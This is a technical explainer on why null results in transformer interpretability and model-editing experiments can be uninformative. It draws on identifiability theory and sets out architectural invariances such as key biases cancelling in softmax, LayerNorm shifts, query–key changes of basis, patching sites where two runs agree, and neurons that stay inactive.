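# Non-identifiability and Null Results in Interpretability and Model Editing

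## What a null result claims, and what identifiability means

A null result is an experimental result that shows no effect distinguishable from zero. Null results are common in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, because researchers learn what a part of a network does largely by interfering with it and watching the output. They are also common in model editing, which aims to change a network's behaviour by rewriting some of its weights. In some experiments, interfering with a part could not have changed the output, whatever the part's role in the network, so an unchanged output does not always show that the part is unimportant.

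Suppose a researcher replaces a block of weights in a language model with random numbers and runs the model on 10,000 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy is 0.8412 both before and after the change. The researcher concludes in a paper that the model does not use these weights.

Many other things could produce the same two numbers. The network's arithmetic may cancel out those weights whatever their values. The weights may matter only for French text, when every question was in English. Another part of the network may carry the same information. The model may have lost, say, sixty correct answers and gained sixty others, leaving the total at 8,412. Or the script may have randomised a copy of the weights and then tested the original.

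### Identifiability and observational equivalence

Statisticians and econometricians have a theory for part of this problem. They call a parameter identifiable if data could ever determine its value.

Dufour and Hsiao (2007), in *Identification*, give the standard definitions. Let $F(y,\theta)$ be the probability distribution that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the observable data $y$. Two parameter values $\theta_0$ and $\theta^*$ are observationally equivalent if $F(y,\theta_0)=F(y,\theta^*)$ for almost all possible $y$. The model is identifiable if no two different parameter values are observationally equivalent. A function $g(\theta)$ is identifiable if it has the same value at all observationally equivalent points, so one can sometimes learn a combination of parameters without learning the individual parameters. In their example, a variable is normally distributed with mean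 $\mu_1-\mu_2$. With enough data, one can estimate this difference as precisely as one likes, but not $\mu_1$ or $\mu_2$ individually, because infinitely many pairs $(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ have the same difference.

In theory, a network always produces the same logits (the scores it gives to candidate next tokens) for a given input. So for logits, observational equivalence means having the same outputs on every input.

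Often we can only answer a local version of the question, which is whether some neighbourhood of $\theta_0$ contains no other equivalent point. Rothenberg's *Identification in Parametric Models* (1971) showed that, under weak regularity conditions, such a neighbourhood exists exactly when the information matrix is nonsingular. That matrix has entries $E\left[\frac{\partial \ln f}{\partial \theta_i}\frac{\partial \ln f}{\partial \theta_j}\right]$, where $f$ is the density of the data, and it measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters.

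Biologists who fit differential equations to measurements of cells distinguish structural from practical failures of identifiability. In *On structural and practical identifiability* (2021), Wieland, Hauber and colleagues call a parameter $p_i$ structurally identifiable if equal observables, $y(p)=y(p')$, always imply $p_i=p'_i$. A parameter fails this test because of the model's equations and the choice of what to measure, so even unlimited noise-free data would not help. A practically non-identifiable parameter affects the observables, but the available data leave its confidence interval infinite. More measurements of the same observables make the interval finite.

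Wieland and colleagues use a profile likelihood to distinguish structural from practical non-identifiability. They fix one parameter at a series of values, refit all the others at each value, and plot the quality of the fit. For a structurally non-identifiable parameter, the curve is flat from end to end. In their practically non-identifiable example, it crosses the confidence threshold on only one side. They also warn against relying on the information matrix alone, because it describes only the curvature at the best fit. In one of their biological examples, it wrongly indicates a structural problem where more data would have been enough.

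### Not recoverable, or without effect

A very small model shows where these definitions stop matching the claim that a weight is unused:

$$y = (a+b)\,x + 0\cdot c$$

A model with parameters $a$, $b$ and $c$ takes an input $x$ and produces the observable $y=(a+b)x$. It computes $y=5x$ with $a=2$ and $b=3$, with $a=1$ and $b=4$, or with $a=-95$ and $b=100$, whatever the value of $c$. These settings are observationally equivalent, so the sum $a+b$ is identifiable but $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately are not.

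The Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, has one row $(x_i,\,x_i,\,0)$ for each input $x_i$. A shift of the parameters by $(\delta_a,\delta_b,\delta_c)$ therefore changes the output on that input by $x_i(\delta_a+\delta_b)$. The change vanishes on every input if $\delta_b=-\delta_a$, whatever $\delta_c$ is. So the model has two independent flat directions: $(1,-1,0)$, which trades $a$ against $b$, and $(0,0,1)$, which moves $c$ alone. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on $y$, the information matrix is

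$$\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is zero, so the parameter vector is not identifiable. The determinant does not distinguish the problem with $a$ from the problem with $c$, but the diagonal entries do. The entry for $a$ is positive and grows with every informative measurement, while the entry for $c$ is zero.

An intervention that sets $a$ to 0 and leaves $b$ at 3 reduces the output from $5x$ to $3x$. A researcher who ablates $a$ therefore sees a large effect, even though no amount of data on $x$ and $y$ could have revealed that $a$ was 2. With $a$ and $b$ at their original values, any change to $c$ leaves the output at $5x$.

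"Not uniquely recoverable" means that another combination of parameter values gives the same outputs. "Without effect" means that changing this parameter while holding the others fixed does not change the outputs. A parameter without effect is never uniquely recoverable, but a parameter can have a large effect and still not be uniquely recoverable.

The two claims are easy to confuse. Villaverde and Banga (2017), in *Dynamical compensation in biological systems as a particular case of structural non-identifiability*, match an exactly zero sensitivity with a lack of structural identifiability, and remark that one could change such a parameter a thousand-fold without any effect. That is true of $c$ but not of $a$. *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries* (2026) can invite the opposite mistake. It calls a parameter globally identifiable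 if any change in it changes the outputs. The parameter $a$ fails this definition, which also ranges over all admissible values of the other parameters, because $b$ can undo the change. A quick reading could miss this, since changing $a$ alone does change $y$.

Canova and Sala (2006), in *Back to square one*, distinguish two identification problems in macroeconomic models: under-identification, when a parameter disappears from the quantity the researcher fits, and partial identification, when two parameters enter it only jointly.

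A neural network's weights can affect its output even when they can't be identified from it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a linear network $f(x)=xW_1W_2$. Replacing $W_1$ with $W_1O$ and $W_2$ with $O^{-1}W_2$, where $O$ is any rotation, leaves the output unchanged. Nobody could therefore recover either matrix from the network's behaviour, even though setting either one to zero makes the output zero.

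Researchers usually don't need to recover a trained network's weights from its outputs, because they have the weights on file, but they don't know what the weights do. The claim that matters for a null result is therefore "without effect".

Much of the interpretability literature uses "identifiability" in a different sense, to mean that an explanation is unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. Many different subnetworks reproduced its behaviour with zero error, and a single subnetwork could be validly interpreted as implementing several different sets of logic gates. This does not settle whether any particular neuron has an effect. *The Dead Salmons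 of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as causally overdetermined, meaning that several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour. This connects the two subjects, because overdetermination can allow incompatible explanations to fit equally well and can also allow an ablation to change nothing.

### Relative to which observable, and which inputs

What a researcher can learn about the toy model depends on the experiment. If they test it only at $x=0$, every entry of the Jacobian is zero, so $a$ and $b$ look as inert as $c$. If they test it on many inputs but record only the sign of $y$, they miss the change from $5x$ to $3x$, because both have the same sign for every $x$, although setting $a$ to $-4$ would have flipped the sign. If they can measure the intermediate product $ax$ as well as $y$, they can fully recover $a$.

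That last step is a standard remedy. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) recommends measuring additional internal variables, and notes that, strictly speaking, this changes the model, because a model includes its list of outputs. Similarly, *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) treats structural identifiability as a property of the equations and the observation scheme together.

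Canova and Sala analyze a more complicated case, a model with three equations for output, inflation and the interest rate. Economists commonly fit such models to the way these variables respond to shocks. In the solution, the three coefficients on expected future output and inflation drop out of the responses, but they do appear in the constant terms that set the long-run levels. A researcher who adds those levels to the data learns something about these coefficients but can't recover all of them, because six unknowns enter only three constants.

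So "this weight has no effect" is true or false only once we specify a readout and a set of inputs. In the opening example, the evidence concerns accuracy on 10,000 English questions, but "unused" implies much more than that.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the cases ahead concern decoder-only transformers, which Ferrando and colleagues describe. Such a model splits text into tokens and gives each token position a vector of $d$ numbers, called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention block and then a feed-forward block read the stream and add their outputs to it.

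Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head multiplies the stream at the current position $i$ by a learned matrix to get a query $q_i$. At every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it uses two more matrices to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The head then computes

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}}$$

where $d_h$ is the width of the head. The formula on the right is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head adds up the values $v_j$ with these weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and writes the result to the stream. Some models also add a learned constant, a bias, to each query, key and value. Ferrando and colleagues name Llama, PaLM and OLMo among the models that leave such biases out.

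The feed-forward block multiplies the stream by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. People often interpret the block as a memory in which each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ detects a pattern and the matching row of $W_{\text{out}}$ is what the block adds to the stream when that pattern is present.

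Modern models normalise the stream before passing it to each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. An unembedding matrix turns the final state of the stream into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

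Researchers intervene on this machinery in four main ways.

- Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on some other input.
- Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In the version that *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes, the model first gets a clean input that it answers correctly, then a slightly altered input that it gets wrong. The researcher copies one activation from the clean run into the altered run and measures how much the logit of the right answer gains on that of the wrong one.
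- Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) builds its steering vectors from differences between activations under contrasting conditions.
- Model editing changes the stored weights, so the change persists. ROME and MEMIT, two widely used editing methods, solve for a new value vector at feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, as *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) explains.

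### What can produce a measured zero

Ferrando and colleagues state the usual inference for input tokens: if deleting a token does not change the logit or probability of the prediction, the token has no influence. People reason in the same way about heads, weights and directions. The inference holds only after the other six causes in this table are ruled out.

| Cause of the zero | In the toy model | In a network |
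|---|---|---|
| The architecture makes the output invariant | $c$ has a fixed factor of 0 | Softmax cancels the biases on attention keys |
| The inputs do not engage the parameter | Every test uses $x=0$ | A weight matters for French and the test set is English |
| Other components compensate | $a$ falls by 1 and $b$ rises by 1 | A later head makes up for the ablated one |
| The readout cannot register the change | The researcher records only the sign of $y$ | Logits move but the top answer stays the same |
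| The intervention never took place | The code changes a copy of $a$ | The script evaluates the original weights |
| There are too few data | The shift in $y$ is tiny beside the noise | A small effect, tested on a few hundred sampled answers |
| The effect is truly absent | Training has set a learnable factor on $c$ to 0 | The network could have used the component and does not |

The first and last rows are easy to confuse because $c$ has no effect in either. Suppose the model were $y=(a+b)x+w\cdot c$, where $w$ is a trainable parameter. If training drives $w$ to zero, then changing $c$ has no effect in this particular network, and the null result is a finding about what the network learned. Another training run might have come out differently. If the formula instead fixes $w$ at zero, every network of that design gives the same null result, both before and after training, so the experiment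 could not have been informative.

More data alone would resolve only one of the rows. If a change in $c$ shifted $y$ by 0.001 under noise with standard deviation 1, a comparison of 1,000 measurements with the change and 1,000 without it would have a standard error of about 0.045, some 45 times the effect, so a non-significant difference would be no evidence that the effect is absent. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take eight million measurements on each side. In the other rows, a larger sample of the same kind gives the same zero with a narrower error bar, which makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

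The causes can also occur together. If a script edits a copy of the weights instead of the model being tested, the measured effect will be zero on any test set and with any readout. After the script is fixed, the result may still be zero because the readout is too coarse to detect the effect.

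## Parameters that cannot change a transformer's output

Some parameters have no effect on a transformer's output for any input, because they cancel out in the network's formulas. An invariance is a change to parameters or activations that leaves a specified observable exactly the same, and transformers have several kinds. The simplest involves the bias on attention keys, which in many models can take any value without affecting the output.

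### Why the key bias drops out

Suppose the key at position $j$ is $k_j+b$, where $k_j$ is the part computed from the text and $b$ is the bias. Its score against the query $q_i$ is then

$$\frac{q_i\cdot(k_j+b)}{\sqrt{d_h}}=s_{ij}+\delta_i,\qquad \delta_i=\frac{q_i\cdot b}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score without the bias. The extra term $\delta_i$ depends on the query but not on $j$, so the bias adds the same number to the score of every key. Softmax turns that shift into a common factor, which cancels:

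$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+\delta_i}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}+\delta_i}}=\frac{e^{\delta_i}\,e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{\delta_i}\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}}=\alpha_{ij}$$

Different queries get different shifts, but this doesn't matter because softmax treats each query separately.

For a query $q=(1,0)$ and two keys, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the scores without the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ are 1 and 0, and softmax gives the keys weights of 0.731 and 0.269. Adding a bias of $b=(5,7)$ changes the keys to $(6,7)$ and $(5,8)$ and the scores to 6 and 5. The gap between the scores is still 1, so the weights stay the same.

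Unlike a key bias, a query bias affects the attention weights. In *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) expands the score with both biases into four terms. The two terms that contain the key bias are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax, but another term multiplies the query bias by $k_j$, which differs from key to key.

Since the cancellation holds for every value of the key bias $b$, the output and any training loss that depends only on it have zero gradient with respect to $b$. Training therefore can't give the key bias a function, and its stored values reflect initialisation, weight decay and rounding errors.

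### The measured case

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi reported this result in 2020. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) derived it independently in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* and tested it on the base and large versions of two language models, RoBERTa and BART, using the first 100 sentences of the Wikipedia article on machine learning. They replaced every element of one type of bias, in all attention blocks at once, with 0, 1, 10 or random numbers between −5 and 5. They then recorded the largest change in any element of the final hidden states, rounded up to a power of ten.

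The bound for key biases was $10^{-4}$ in RoBERTa-base and $10^{-5}$ in the other three models, for all four replacements. The bound for query and value biases ranged from 1 to 100.

They also measured accuracy on three classification tasks, using models based on RoBERTa-large and the random replacements. The tasks were to decide whether a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether two questions are duplicates (QQP).

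| Task | Original | Random key biases | Random query biases | Random value biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.9644 | 0.9644 | 0.7007 | 0.4908 |
| MNLI | 0.9060 | 0.9060 | 0.4101 | 0.3182 |
| QQP | 0.9214 | 0.9214 | 0.6434 | 0.3682 |

The last two columns make the key-bias column much more convincing, because they show that the script did modify the models it tested and that these accuracies could change. The value-bias figures also match the share of a single label in each validation set (for example, 428 of the 872 SST-2 sentences are negative), so those models were probably giving the same answer every time.

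The hidden states did change slightly, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. In exact arithmetic, the softmax of $(0.1, 0.2)$ equals the softmax of $(5.1, 5.2)$. Namazifar and colleagues found that in the neural network library PyTorch, the two agree only to about $10^{-9}$. Such errors accumulate over hundreds of dimensions and many layers. A measured change of $10^{-5}$ is therefore compatible with an exact invariance, but only the derivation rules out a very small real effect.

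Removing key biases before training made no detectable difference either. Namazifar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small and RoBERTa-base from scratch with and without key biases, using three random seeds for each version. GPT-2's average test loss was 2.9251 with the biases and 2.9250 without them, and RoBERTa's was 5.8890 with them and 5.8909 without. Three seeds are too few to rule out a small difference, though in theory there should be none.

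### Where the invariance fails

RoBERTa, BART and GPT-2 represent word order by adding a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. Most recent language models instead use rotary position embedding, which acts inside the attention heads. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_t$ is the rotation for position $t$, the score becomes

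$$(R_iq_i)\cdot\big(R_j(k_j+b)\big)=q_i^{\top}R_{j-i}\,k_j+q_i^{\top}R_{j-i}\,b$$

because $R_i^{\top}R_j=R_{j-i}$, an identity that *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) uses in its proofs. The bias term now depends on $j$, so it no longer adds the same number to every score.

In the earlier example, suppose that the first key keeps its direction relative to the query and the second turns by 90 degrees, which takes $(x,y)$ to $(-y,x)$. Without the bias, the second key becomes $(-1,0)$ and the scores are 1 and −1. With the bias, the second key goes from $(5,8)$ to $(-8,5)$ and the scores are 6 and −8. Adding $b$ therefore raises the first score by 5 and lowers the second by 7, which reduces the second key's weight from 0.119 to less than one in a million.

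Under rotary embedding, a key bias therefore makes a head favour some distances over others, in a way that varies with the query. The visibility of this effect depends on which coordinates are biased and how long the text is. Coordinate pair $m$ turns by $B^{-2(m-1)/d_h}$ radians per token, where $B$ is a fixed base. With $B=10{,}000$ and a head width of 128, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, but the slowest turns by only about 0.7 degrees over 100 tokens. On a short prompt, a bias on the slowest pair adds nearly the same number to every score. A null result in that case would be an example of practical non-identifiability, and a longer prompt could reveal the effect.

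Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models (2024) have key biases and use rotary embedding, so the softmax argument doesn't explain a null result for their key biases. EleutherAI's Pythia models, which researchers often use for interpretability, rotate only a quarter of each head's coordinates, so the key biases on the other three quarters still cancel in the softmax.

The order of operations also matters for interventions on activations. Even in a model without key biases, a researcher can add the same vector to all of a head's keys while the model runs. Softmax cancels the vector if the code adds it after the rotation, but the attention weights can change if the code adds it before the rotation or to only some keys.

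Normalising the keys also breaks the invariance. Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 all normalise their queries and keys. Suppose a model applies RMSNorm to the keys in the example, with no rotation. Without the bias, the normalised keys are $(1.41,0)$ and $(0,1.41)$, and the weights are 0.804 and 0.196. With the bias, the keys $(6,7)$ and $(5,8)$ become $(0.92,1.07)$ and $(0.75,1.20)$, and the weights are 0.543 and 0.457. RMSNorm divides the two biased keys by different numbers, so the bias no longer adds the same amount to both scores.

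These three models have no key biases of their own, so the exception matters for them when someone adds a common vector to the keys before the normalisation. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, leave biases out of their formulas for queries and keys, on the grounds that softmax cancels some of the resulting terms and constant directions in the input can reproduce the rest. The first reason applies to the plain dot product, but not to a key bias inside the variant they call QKV-Norm, which normalises queries, keys and values after computing them. The second reason shows only that other parameters could replace a bias, not that the bias has no effect.

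A further exception comes from learned sinks. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models (2025) give each head a trainable number $c$ that takes part in the softmax without belonging to any token:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{c}+\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}}$$

A key bias multiplies every term except $e^{c}$ by $e^{\delta_i}$, so the factor no longer cancels. With $c=0$ and scores of 1 and 0, the two keys receive weights of 0.576 and 0.212, and the rest goes to the sink. If the bias adds 5 to both scores, the weights become 0.730 and 0.268. Their ratio is unchanged, but their combined weight rises from 0.788 to 0.998, which makes the head's output about 27% larger. The gpt-oss models also have key biases and rotary embedding, so both exceptions apply to them.

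Researchers also use the term "attention sink" for an ordinary token, usually the first in the text, that receives a lot of attention. This token has a key like any other and gets the same bias, so it doesn't break the invariance.

### Shifts and scalings of the output and the stream

The same property of softmax applies at the end of the network, where it turns the logits $z_t$ into probabilities. For any number $c$,

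$$\operatorname{softmax}(z_1+c,\dots,z_V+c)=\operatorname{softmax}(z_1,\dots,z_V)$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. An edit that raises every logit by 3 therefore leaves all probabilities, and all differences between logits, unchanged. The raw logit of the right answer does rise by 3, so a researcher who tracked that alone would report an effect that no probability reflects.

The unembedding matrix has flat directions because adding the same vector $g$ to every row leaves the softmax output unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey of such invariances by Zhao, Walters and Yu, gives the general result for any matrix that feeds a softmax. If $w_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$ and $h$ is the final normalised state, then $(w_t+g)\cdot h=w_t\cdot h+g\cdot h$. The last term is the same for all tokens, so it cancels in the softmax. The cancellation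 requires the logits to go straight into the softmax. Google's Gemma 2 first passes them through a function that limits their size, so a shift before that function can change the probabilities.

LayerNorm produces another invariance, because it subtracts the mean. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be the vector whose coordinates all equal one. Then

$$\operatorname{LayerNorm}(x+c\mathbf{1})=\operatorname{LayerNorm}(x)$$

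for any number $c$. Leaving aside the learned scale and shift, LayerNorm turns $(3,1)$ into $(1,-1)$, and it also turns $(13,11)$ into $(1,-1)$. RMSNorm, by contrast, turns $(3,1)$ into about $(1.34,0.45)$, and $(13,11)$ into $(1.08,0.91)$.

In GPT-2, every block reads the residual stream through a LayerNorm, and so does the unembedding. If a researcher adds $c\mathbf{1}$ to the stream at layer 5, the constant stays in the stream, but each LayerNorm removes it from what the later blocks and the unembedding receive. A steering vector with equal coordinates therefore has no effect on GPT-2's output, except through rounding errors when the vector is very large. In a Llama model, which uses RMSNorm, the same vector can change the output.

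Any steering vector $v$ is the sum of a part proportional to the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$, set by the mean of $v$'s coordinates, and a remainder. Only the remainder has an effect in GPT-2. If two steering vectors have the same length but their means differ in magnitude, their remainders have different lengths.

The effect of a constant also depends on where the model normalises. RoBERTa normalises the residual stream after adding each block's output, which immediately removes a constant in that output. A constant added after the normalisation goes straight into the next block.

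Some software uses these invariances to simplify weights when it loads a model. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, can subtract the mean from the weights and biases that write to the stream and centre the unembedding so that the logits have a mean of zero, according to its *further comments* page. The resulting weights differ from those in the original file but give the same probabilities. The library can also centre weights after merging a normalisation layer into its neighbours, but the documentation of *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* says that users should switch this off for models with RMSNorm.

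Normalisation also discards a vector's length. As Menary and colleagues put it, RMSNorm projects a vector onto a sphere, so $x$ and $2x$ give the same result, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Doubling the residual stream after the last block therefore leaves the logits unchanged. Doubling it earlier usually changes them, because the later blocks add outputs of the original size to a stream that is now twice as long.

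The same reasoning applies to a whole weight matrix in a model that normalises its keys. Doubling a key matrix in Qwen3 should change the output only by rounding error, because the normalisation undoes the doubling. In GPT-2, which doesn't normalise its keys, the same edit doubles every attention score except for the part contributed by the key bias.

### Changes that need two matrices

The value bias had the largest effect on accuracy in the experiments of Namazifar and colleagues, yet nobody could recover it from the network's behaviour. A head's attention weights sum to one, so its value bias $b_V$ adds the same vector to the head's mixture of values at every position. The output matrix then turns that vector into $W_Ob_V$, and the attention block adds its own output bias $b_O$. Morrow points out that only the total over all heads,

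$$b_O+\sum_h W_O^h\,b_V^h,$$

can affect the output. A researcher could set every value bias to zero and put the missing amount into $b_O$ without changing anything. This is the situation of $a$ and $b$ in the toy model $y=(a+b)x$. Learned sinks are again an exception, because the weights on the real tokens no longer sum to one.

Queries and keys have a larger invariance of the same sort. For any invertible matrix $S$, multiply the head's queries by $S$ and its keys by $S^{-\top}$, the transpose of the inverse. The dot product is unchanged:

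$$(Sq)\cdot(S^{-\top}k)=q^{\top}S^{\top}S^{-\top}k=q\cdot k$$

In terms of weights, $W_Q$ becomes $SW_Q$, $W_K$ becomes $S^{-\top}W_K$, and any query bias $b_Q$ becomes $Sb_Q$. Values and outputs have a similar invariance because the network uses only the product $W_OW_V$. Replacing $W_V$ with $SW_V$, its bias $b_V$ with $Sb_V$, and $W_O$ with $W_OS^{-1}$ leaves that product and the head's contribution unchanged. Zhao and colleagues describe both as changes of basis, and note that a layer's heads can also be reordered if each head's matrices move together.

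van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, counts the flat directions for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads of width 64 each. Each head allows one $64\times64$ matrix $S$ between queries and keys and another between values and outputs:

$$2\times12\times12\times64^2=1{,}179{,}648$$

The paper adds 293,761 directions for rotations of the whole residual stream that leave $\mathbf{1}$ fixed, for a total of 1,473,409, or about 1.3% of the 117 million parameters it counts. These rotations require separate changes to the embedding and unembedding matrices. GPT-2 uses a single matrix for both, and the learned scale in the final LayerNorm generally means that the two would need different changes. The released model therefore has the 1,179,648 directions counted before the rotations, but generally not the additional ones.

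The count leaves out biases and shifts, but one can work these out from the model's dimensions.

| Change that leaves GPT-2 small's probabilities as they were | Flat directions | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to a key bias | 9,216 | The key bias alone |
| A constant across all the coordinates that one input, bias or position writes to the stream | 47,128 | One matrix or bias alone |
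| Moving a value bias into the output bias | 9,216 | Two bias vectors |
| A change of basis between queries and keys | 589,824 | Query matrix, query bias and key matrix |
| A change of basis between values and outputs | 589,824 | Value matrix, value bias and output matrix |
| A common shift of all output logits | 768 | Token embeddings and position embeddings |

The second row excludes the token embeddings because GPT-2 reuses them for the unembedding. For the same reason, the shift in the last row, which adds $g$ to every token's vector, would also change the input unless we subtract $g$ from every position vector. The table omits some changes to a LayerNorm's learned scale and shift that can be offset by changing the matrices applied to its output.

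About 95% of the flat directions in the table need coordinated changes to at least two sets of parameters, but most null results in editing and ablation come from experiments that change only one set. In the earlier example, doubling $W_Q$ and its bias while leaving $W_K$ alone changes the scores from 1 and 0 to 2 and 0, and raises the first key's weight from 0.731 to 0.881. An edit $\Delta$ to the query matrix leaves every score unchanged on all inputs only if $W_K^{\top}\Delta=0$. When the rows of $W_K$ are linearly independent, the only solution is $\Delta=0$. So if someone edits a query matrix and the output doesn't change, the change-of-basis invariance is almost never the explanation.

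Rotating a head's queries and keys together can change the result of an experiment on a single coordinate. With $q=(1,0)$, setting the query's second coordinate to zero has no effect, because it is already zero. Rotating the query and both keys by 30 degrees leaves all the scores unchanged, but the query becomes $(0.866,0.5)$. Setting its second coordinate to zero now moves the first key's weight from 0.731 to 0.765. The two versions of the head compute the same function, but the same ablation gives a null result in one and an effect in the other. In a model like GPT-2, a null result for one coordinate of a query therefore depends as much on the basis in which training left the weights as on what the head does.

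Rotary embedding removes most of this freedom between queries and keys. Morrow shows that $S$ must give the same result whether it acts before or after the position-dependent rotations. This leaves one free angle and one free scale for each pair of coordinates, so a head of width 64 has 64 flat directions between queries and keys instead of 4,096. The value–output freedom remains because rotary embedding doesn't act on values.

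Van Nierop's figure of 201 million redundant parameters for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model is too high because it ignores rotary embedding. About 84 million of those parameters come from changes of basis between queries and keys. Morrow's result reduces that part to about 0.66 million and the total to about 118 million.

Training can change a transformer's weights in ways that don't affect its output. Morrow trained a small GPT-style model on Shakespeare and measured the imbalance between its query and key matrices, using a quantity that would stay constant under ideal gradient descent. It stayed nearly constant under plain stochastic gradient descent, but not under AdamW, a widely used optimiser. Rebalancing the matrices every 200 steps, while preserving their product, did not worsen the loss. These are single runs of one small model, but they agree with the algebra. Two checkpoints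 can therefore have very different weights even when the network's behaviour has changed little.

The table covers invariances that hold for every setting of the weights, and van Nierop acknowledges that the paper may not include every symmetry. Zhao and colleagues also describe hidden symmetries in networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, if a neuron computes $\operatorname{ReLU}(ax+b)$ with $a=0$, changing $b$ from $0$ to $-1$ leaves its output at zero for every input. With $a=1$, the same change would alter the output for every positive $x$.

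## Interventions that have no effect on the inputs tested

Some interventions have no effect on any text because a transformer's formulas are invariant to them. Other null results depend on the inputs, position or stage of training tested, even though the part of the model being changed does affect the output in general.

### Patching where the two runs agree

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, illustrates activation patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If patching an activation from the first run into the second doesn't move the answer from Rome towards Paris, *PatchLens* concludes that the relevant information lies elsewhere.

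Both prompts begin with "The". Since no position can attend to later ones, the activation at "The" is the same in both runs at every layer, and the patch replaces a vector with an identical one. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) call patching before the first changed token "pointless" for this reason and leave those positions out of their results.

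The activation at "The" carries no information about which landmark the prompt names, but the model may still use it. Patching only tests the difference between the two runs, so it can't rule this out. Ablating the activation could have a large effect, especially since the first token often receives a lot of attention. Patching it from a prompt with a different first token could also have a large effect.

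Patching some sites also has no effect because they come too late in the network. After the last attention block, positions can no longer exchange information, so a patch at "Tower" can't change the prediction at "in", though the same patch in an earlier layer could.

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction of an activation. *An interpretability illusion for activation patching* gives the result as

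$$u_{\text{patched}}=u_A+(c_B-c_A)\,v$$

where $u_A$ is the original activation, $v$ is a direction of length one, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the two runs' coordinates along it. If the coordinates are equal, the patch does nothing. Two English prompts may have almost the same coordinate along a direction that separates English from French, so a researcher would need a French prompt to see what the direction does.

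The right site to patch can also change with the input. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables. With one row to predict, the input had 265 positions, and only patching the position of the missing label fully restored the original output. With 64 rows to predict, patching any single position restored at most a small part of it.

### Neurons and features that stay inactive

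Meta's OPT language models use ReLU in their feed-forward blocks, so a neuron with a negative input adds nothing to the residual stream. On such inputs, ablating the neuron or replacing its row of $W_{\text{out}}$ with any other values does not change the output.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded which OPT neurons were ever active on over 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopedia articles, law, code and mathematics. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were never active. These inactive neurons were all in the first half of the network. They may be impossible to activate, or they may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the data. If tokens were independent, a neuron that was inactive on 20 million tokens would have an activation rate of at most about one token in 6.7 million, with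 95% confidence. Neighbouring tokens are related, so the real upper bound is higher.

Many of the other neurons in those layers respond to very few tokens. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 neurons that each detect between one and five tokens. One in layer 5 responds to "weather", with or without a capital letter or a preceding space, so ablating it on text without that word will usually have no effect. Voita and colleagues also found neurons that are active only at the first few positions, whatever the text. Ablating such a neuron at the end of long prompts would miss its effect.

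Inactivity on one prompt is weak evidence about other prompts. In a test of factual knowledge, *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that fewer than 10% of inactive neurons stayed inactive on every example. The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which are trained to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that rare features often look dead in counts from a single batch, so it tracks each feature's largest absolute activation over ten to fifty million tokens.

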